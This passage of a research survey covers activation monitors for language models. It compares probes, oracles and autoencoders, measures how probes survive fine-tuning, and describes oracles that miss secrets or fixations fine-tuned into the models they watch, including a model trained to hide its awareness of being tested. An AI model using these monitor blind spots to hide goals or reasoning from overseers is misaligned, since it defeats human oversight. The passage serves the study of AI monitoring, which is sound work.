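The researchers also scored the trained monitors separately on the examples where the original and the paraphrase have different labels. An example entered the dataset only if the model followed the hint in both versions, so the labels can differ only if the model's answer without the hint depends on the wording. Like a disagreement set between two models, this subset excludes easy cases where a general impression of the post is enough to predict the label. All monitors in this comparison received the original wording.

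Every method did worse on these examples. The AUROC of the answer-probability baseline was up to 0.275 lower than on the other examples. The original monitors had the highest average for all four models, often with a larger lead than on the full test set. The subset contains only about 130 to 170 test examples per run, so its results are less precise.

The baseline's failure makes sense if the model is nearly undecided on these posts. Let s be the model's preference for the hinted answer without the hint, measured as a difference in log probabilities, and let d be the amount the hint adds to it. The label is 1 when s is negative, but the baseline uses only s + d. If d were always the same, the baseline would rank every example correctly. If d instead varies between 2.5 and 3.5, two clear cases with s at −3 and 3 have sums of at most 0.5 and at least 5.5, so the baseline still ranks them correctly.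 But two close cases with s at −0.2 and 0.2 could have sums of 3.3 and 2.7, which reverses their order.

Small changes in context could affect the other monitors in the same way. If adding a system prompt shifts s by 0.3, the model's unhinted answer stays the same when s is −3 but changes when s is −0.2. A monitor trained on the replay would then be reading a different preference from the one behind the label. The original run avoids this problem because the hint comes after the post in the Scruples prompts. Activations don't depend on later text, so the model's activations for the post are the same with and without the hint.

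This would explain why the original run helps most on close cases, but the researchers did not investigate the cause. They could test this explanation by rerunning the neutral questions with the added system prompt and checking whether the monitor's extra errors fall on posts where the model's answer changes.

### Forecasting the effect of a hint

The monitors described so far read the model after it has processed the hint. In a further experiment, Qwen3-14B answered the neutral question without a hint. The monitor then received a particular hint in its own question and predicted whether that hint would have changed the model's answer. Monitors trained on the original run again did best, so their advantage doesn't depend on reading the model while a hint is changing its answer.

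As in the earlier hint-removal task, the monitor may rely partly on self-simulation, because it runs on the watched model's own weights and its question includes the hint.

### The missing comparison with another model

The altered-context tests all rerun the watched model, and the trained monitors are all LoRAs on that model. The experiments therefore measure what the original run adds to a second reading by the same model. They don't show how well a different model would do.

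The gain of about 0.01 from Qwen's original run doesn't establish whether the monitor needs to be built from Qwen. This could be tested by training a LoRA on Gemma, with the same labels, to predict from Qwen's transcripts whether the hint had changed Qwen's answers. A score of 0.96 would leave an operator little reason to build the monitor from Qwen, while a score of 0.80 would mean that Qwen's weights matter a great deal.

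### Activation tools compared with an outside reader

*Would this change your answer?* does use an outside model as its baseline. Its test cases come from CHIVE, an automated pipeline that looks for unexpected behaviour, mostly in responses to real users' prompts, and then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns, apparently because the inputs' names suggested a maximum and a minimum. With the inputs renamed a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

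Each test question was whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the frequency of a particular behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers found the right answer by running the edited prompt, and kept only questions where the change was at least 50 points or at most 15. A predicting model then estimated the probability from the transcript, either alone or with up to five calls to a tool that reads the watched model's activations. The tools were an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder with a written description of each feature.

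The table shows the AUROCs for 1,294 questions about Gemma-3-27B:

| What the predicting model could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

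None of the tools improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's considerably worse. Allowing more calls or more tokens per call didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 automatically revise the prompts overnight. The tools also didn't help with questions about Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning.

The tools did affect the predicting model's answers. When that model was Opus, they reversed between 8% and 16% of its yes-or-no answers, usually to "no effect". The natural language autoencoder lowered Opus's accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

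The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly named the cause in only three of 479 cases where an edit changed Gemma's behaviour. Weaker clues were common, but adding them to a prediction based on the transcript raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

Some descriptions were misleading. In one case, Gemma looked up the streamer "xqc" although the user hadn't named anyone. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

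### Why the two results differ

The monitors that benefited from the original run were trained on thousands of labelled examples of the question they had to answer. The tools in *Would this change your answer?* are general-purpose, and the model using them wasn't trained on the task. A null result for the tools therefore doesn't mean that the activations lack the information.

*Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, a blog post by jaisood, gives evidence that the tools can miss information that is present in the activations. Descriptions from two released autoencoders could be used to tell which answer the model gave (AUROC 0.992) and which way someone had pressed it (0.814), but they were poor for telling whether the pressure had changed the answer (0.601). Linear probes on the same activations did better on this last question by 0.06 to 0.28. An activation oracle also did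 poorly in the sycophancy test in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. Both studies used Scruples posts.

The baselines also differ, since the altered-context experiments compare two readings by the watched model, whereas the tools had to add something to a reading by a much stronger model. The tools were also tested on more varied questions, covering many kinds of behaviour and edits instead of one repeated question about a hint. A gain of 0.01 could easily go unnoticed in tests of this size. In a related comparison on 1,497 questions about Qwen3-8B, the 95% confidence interval extended about 0.02 in each direction.

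Opus, with no training on the task, predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to predict itself. Trying to keep the fine-tuned version's ordinary behaviour almost identical to that of the model it was describing did not improve its predictions. An outside model trained on the same data also matched a model trained to predict itself. These results suggest that the watched model's weights add little for such questions. But fine-tuning changes how a model processes the transcript, so these experiments don't test access to the original activations.

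Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which uses similar tools to evaluate new models. In their summary of *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers say most case studies from those evaluations don't report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone. They advise treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive, but note that real investigations often involve more complex behaviour than their tests and ask what the model believed, not what would have changed its actions.

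The researchers re-examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each for five possible explanations. In every case, both models included the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had replied in Russian to English prompts, and the published cause was faulty training data. Opus 4.1 guessed this first in nine of ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in three. An investigator still has to find out which guess is right, and the tools did not help with that kind of judgement in the prompt-editing tests.

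## What happens to a monitor when the model it watches is updated

Fine-tuning creates the smallest differences between two models, and it is the kind of change operators encounter most often. A fine-tuned model keeps the original's layers and activation length, so an old monitor runs on it without an adapter. The coordinates also stay almost the same, because training starts from the old weights and usually changes them only a little. But the directions of some concepts may shift slightly, and training can add or suppress concepts.

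Suppose the original model's activation for a text x is h(x) and the fine-tuned model's is h(x) + d(x). For a probe with weights w,

new score = old score + w·d(x)

Movement perpendicular to w does not change the scores. Movement along w that is the same for every text shifts all scores equally, which changes the false-positive rate but not the AUROC. Only movement along w that varies between texts can change the ranking of the texts.

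Earlier work suggested that probes often keep working after a model is updated. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Shrivastava and Holtzman that probes trained on base models, which have learned only to predict text, often work on the versions trained to follow instructions. Dictionaries of features are less reliable. One trained on the base version of Gemma 2B reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly.

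### How often old probes fail

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and ran the old probes on the new activations. Five updates quantized the model, storing its weights at lower precision. Three each added a LoRA, trained on general instructions, on refusing harmful requests, or on removing personal information from text. Another three merged those LoRAs into the weights. The last added a QLoRA, a LoRA trained on top of a quantized model.

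The study counts a loss of at least 0.05 in AUROC as a large drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Median loss of AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all forms | 0.002–0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization is meant to preserve a model's outputs, and it apparently preserves most of the activations' geometry too. Fine-tuning doesn't have to preserve the outputs. QLoRA had the worst results, but the comparison doesn't control for training data, because the QLoRA model was trained only on refusal data while the LoRA figures are averages over three datasets.

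The percentages come from 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training run. The five training runs in each set differ only in which part of the same data the probe learned from, so there are 504 distinct cases, and the percentages are less certain than they would be with 2,520.

The concept mattered about as much as the update. The next table includes the quantized models, which lowers the typical loss.

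| What the probe detects | AUROC before | Median loss of AUROC | Median loss of recall at 1% false positives | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 0.089 | 6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 0.024 | 10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 0.014 | 11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Unsafe prompts among similar safe ones | 0.993 | 0.005 | 3.3 points | 7.9% |

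AUROC again understates the damage to an alarm. The probe for high-stakes situations lost little AUROC but more recall than any of the others.

Probes for personal information account for about three-quarters of the failures. They were also the closest to the 0.70 limit before the updates. The study suggests that whether a text contains a phone number or an address is a narrow property, which models may represent along directions that fine-tuning easily shifts. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also taught the models to handle personal information differently.

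### Repairing a probe without labels

The old probes lost accuracy mostly because the updated model represented the same information along a different direction. In a sample of 42 cases, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy.

It takes less work to keep the old probe and adapt the new activations to it. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions and fits a linear map A that turns the new activations into the old ones. The operator then applies the old probe to A·h′, where h′ is the new activation. This is the easiest setting for the linear adapter described earlier, because the two versions share a tokenizer and their layers correspond one to one.

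The study tried this on 216 cases, of which 111 had lost enough accuracy to need repair. The map repaired all 111 by a lenient criterion, which counted a repair if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought the score above 0.70. But the recoveries were nearly complete. For personal information, the repaired probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the improvement depended on matching the same text across versions.

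An operator therefore doesn't need new training labels after an ordinary fine-tune, though someone has to keep the old model long enough to run the prompts through it. Checking the repaired monitor also takes little work for these four concepts, because their labels describe the text and so still apply after the update.

For the same reason, we can't infer much from the results about concepts that concern the model's own state. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* calls one of its probes "refusal-compliance", but that probe learns to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them, whether or not the model refuses. Its stability under refusal training shows that the model still distinguishes unsafe prompts from safe ones, but a probe for the model's decision to refuse might not survive.

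### Predicting which probes will fail

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* also tried to predict the damage before testing the updated model. The predictors used the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and geometric measures such as the distance between the average positive and negative activations.

On a kind of update left out of its training, the predictor's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses. The best simple baseline, which looked up average losses from similar cases, reached 0.58. For a model left out of training, the gain was small, from 0.64 to 0.67. There were only two models, so the predictor had just one to learn from. If an operator could retest only 30% of the probes, using the predictor to choose them would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large losses than simpler methods would.

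This saves little work when retesting means running a few hundred old prompts through the new model. It would be more useful for a concept such as lying, where every update requires new labels, but the study didn't test any such concept.

### Anchored probes after an update

Bakker and Louizos tested whether the reference-example design helps a probe keep working after its model is fine-tuned. They trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. After fine-tuning, the anchored probes still compared new activations with the original model's activations for the anchors. The table gives the range of average AUROC losses across four fine-tuning setups.

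| Model | Ordinary probes, one layer | Anchored probes, one layer | Anchored probe, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.040–0.074 | 0.033–0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.065–0.130 | 0.001–0.012 |

The anchored probe that joined six layers was the most robust in every setup, but the anchors may not be the reason. On the 7B model, anchored probes that read a single layer lost more performance than ordinary probes did in all four setups. Joining layers could help by itself, because an update that badly disturbs one layer then affects the result less. Comparing the six-layer anchored probe with an ordinary probe trained on the same six layers together would show how much the anchors contribute.

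Bakker and Louizos also tried running the anchors through the updated model. If fine-tuning moved the anchors and the new texts together, the angles between them should stay closer to their original values. Re-running the anchors helped some of the single-layer probes but made the six-layer probe worse in several cases. On the 3B model with 512 examples, the six-layer probe's loss rose from about 0.035 to about 0.06.

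Ordinary probes did worse in Bakker and Louizos's study than in the larger benchmark, although both studies used the same collection of unsafe and similar safe prompts and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to refuse. Bakker and Louizos average over layers, while the benchmark reports medians, which barely change when a few layers are badly affected. The two studies also used different refusal data. An operator can't assume from a published figure that a particular probe will still work after a particular update.

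### Updates that change the concept itself

Fine-tuning can also make a distinction easier for probes to detect. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fine-tuned five models on wrong answers and trained probes to separate honest from dishonest conditions. The best probes on the original models had AUROCs between 0.725 and 0.838. After fine-tuning, newly trained probes had AUROCs 0.162 to 0.275 higher. According to the study, these probes may detect a trace of the fine-tuning instead of a stronger representation of honesty. If the representation did become stronger, an operator who repaired an old probe instead of training a new one could miss part of the improvement.

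Monitoring is harder when training teaches a model to stop mentioning something it still recognises. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to leave any mention of the test out of its written reasoning. The symbol therefore labels each response according to the model's own state. They then applied three kinds of monitor built on the original model: linear probes, activation oracles, and the Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes more likely. None of these monitors reliably predicted the symbol from the activations that came before it.

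This is a more demanding test than recognising harmful prompts, but the failure has several possible causes. Fine-tuning may have moved the concept, or the monitors may have been detecting something else all along. The symbol is also an imperfect label, because it seems to mark things that look like exam questions more than evaluations in general. Without a special system prompt, the model used it on 90.8% of questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and on none of the prompts from HarmBench, a safety test. A new probe trained on the fine-tuned model with the symbol as its label would show whether a readable signal exists.

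A score from a probe fitted before an update is hard to interpret when the update was meant to change what the model believes. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits belief probes on unmodified models and runs them on fine-tuned versions. If the score changes, the model may believe something different, or the direction that represents belief may have moved.

### Oracles trained only on the original model

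In *Activation Oracles*, each oracle started as a copy of the original model and was trained only on that model's activations, but most of the tests used versions that had been fine-tuned to hide information.

One set of tests used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that play Taboo, a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. A second test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that follows encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. In a third test, the oracle also beat those methods at identifying which gender a model had learned to assume for its user. In two of the three tests, it matched or beat the best method that needed no access to activations. That method was often to have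 the model continue a user's message beginning "The secret is".

The last test used six models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports, with ordinary chat making up half of each model's training data. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same prompt, and identified the topic of the fine-tuning about as well as the interpretability baseline did. Only one of the six models showed broader misbehaviour, so this mainly tests whether an oracle can name the topic of an update.

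The strength of the fine-tuning seems to matter a lot. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, an oracle trained on unaltered Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time for models fine-tuned only on Taboo conversations. In the tests where the oracle scored 21%, 90% of the fine-tuning data was general chat, though the models and prompts also differed. Ordinary updates are probably closer to this second case.

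### Oracles that miss what their own model hides

An oracle trained on the altered model's activations might be expected to do better, since it has learned from exactly the activations it will have to read. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found the opposite. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book) and trained an oracle on each version's activations. The cooperative versions gave hints, and the strict ones refused attempts to extract the word. For cooperative versions trained only on Taboo data, the results were:

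| Oracle's training activations came from | Named the exact word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

All the oracles did worse on strict versions, and the differences were smaller. Training on a model with the same secret still gave no reliable advantage.

To check that the blind spot belonged to the oracle, the researchers trained one model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". They recorded the probability that each oracle gave to each word while this model was giving hints:

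| Oracle's training activations came from | "Leaf" | "Moon" |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| A model hiding "leaf" | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| A model hiding "moon" | 0.069 | 0.143 |

For each word, the lowest probability came from the oracle trained on the model that had hidden that word. The same pattern held for all five words when the researchers measured how highly each oracle's late layers ranked the secret word of a cooperative model giving hints.

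The watched models' activations still contained the information needed to identify the hidden word. A linear probe on these activations identified it with at least 98% accuracy in every condition, compared with 17% for guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the individual fine-tuned model, because examples from every model appeared in both the training and test data. But probes trained on models fine-tuned in one way also worked on models fine-tuned in another, so they had learned more than how to recognise individual models.

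The hidden word could also still be read from the oracle's own activations. When the models gave hints, a probe on one of the oracle's last layers identified the word about 93% of the time, almost as often as for the oracle trained on the original model. Removing the oracle's LoRA from six of its middle layers multiplied the hidden word's probability by 1.5 to 3. The oracle had evidently learned not to use this information in its answers. It could also be confident when wrong. In one case the "moon" oracle gave its top answer a probability of 0.85 and "moon" almost none, so an operator could not rely on low confidence to flag wrong answers.

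### The activations or the starting weights?

All the oracles in that experiment started from unaltered Qwen3-8B. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues also varied the starting weights. They used versions of OLMo-2-1B with a fixation on either Italian food or military submarines. For each fixation, they built an oracle from the weights and activations of one version. A third oracle came from a checkpoint with neither fixation. They tested all three oracles on seven versions with each fixation, produced by different training methods.

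The Italian-food oracle consistently missed the preference for Italian food, even in versions trained by other methods, but it detected the submarine fixation about as well as the oracle from the normal checkpoint did. Similarly, the submarine oracle missed the submarine fixation but detected the preference for Italian food. The researchers then repeated the test with the Taboo versions of Gemma-2-9B. Oracles made from a Taboo model did worst on that same model and somewhat better on models hiding other words. Oracles made from the original Gemma did best.

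Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that an oracle learns to ignore anything that is present throughout its training but never affects the right answer. Suppose the strength of "leaf" in a model's activations is 0 for most texts and 1 for texts about leaves. Fine-tuning the model to hide the word adds 1 to both, raising them to 1 and 2. An oracle trained on the original model learns to mention leaves when the strength exceeds about 0.5, so it mentions them for every text when it reads the fine-tuned model. An oracle trained on the fine-tuned model has to put the cutoff near 1.5, because its training answers describe only the text, and so it learns to ignore the extra 1. This would also explain why the second oracle's reading of "moon" is less impaired.

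The two experiments together cover three of the four possible combinations:

| Starting weights | Training activations | Result on the hidden concept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Best of the oracles compared |
| Original | Altered | Blind spot |
| Altered | Altered | Blind spot |
| Altered | Original | Not tested |

A monitor copied from the watched model can therefore share its blind spots. But altered activations are enough to cause these blind spots even when the monitor starts from unaltered weights. Neither experiment shows whether altered weights make the problem worse. They might, since a model trained never to say "leaf" could keep that habit after becoming an oracle. One could test this by building an oracle from the altered model and training it on the original model's activations.

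An oracle built from an earlier version of a model may be better at finding what an update introduced than one rebuilt for the new version. This works only if an earlier version without the unwanted behaviour exists. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that some unwanted behaviours emerge during pretraining or develop gradually, which leaves no clean version to start from. The fixations they studied were also fully developed in the models they used, so an oracle built from a checkpoint with a weak form of the behaviour might do better.

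A probe trained with labels for the hidden concept avoids this problem, because it sees examples with and without the concept and the right answer depends on whether the concept is present. An oracle might avoid it in the same way if its training mixed activations from several altered models and included questions about how the models differ, though neither experiment tried this.

The label-free repair of old probes may have the same weakness. The repair learns a map from new activations back to old ones. If an update adds a constant shift for a hidden goal, a map with a constant term will learn to subtract that shift, and the repaired probe would then miss the hidden goal. The repair tests could not have revealed this problem because the four concepts they used vary from prompt to prompt.
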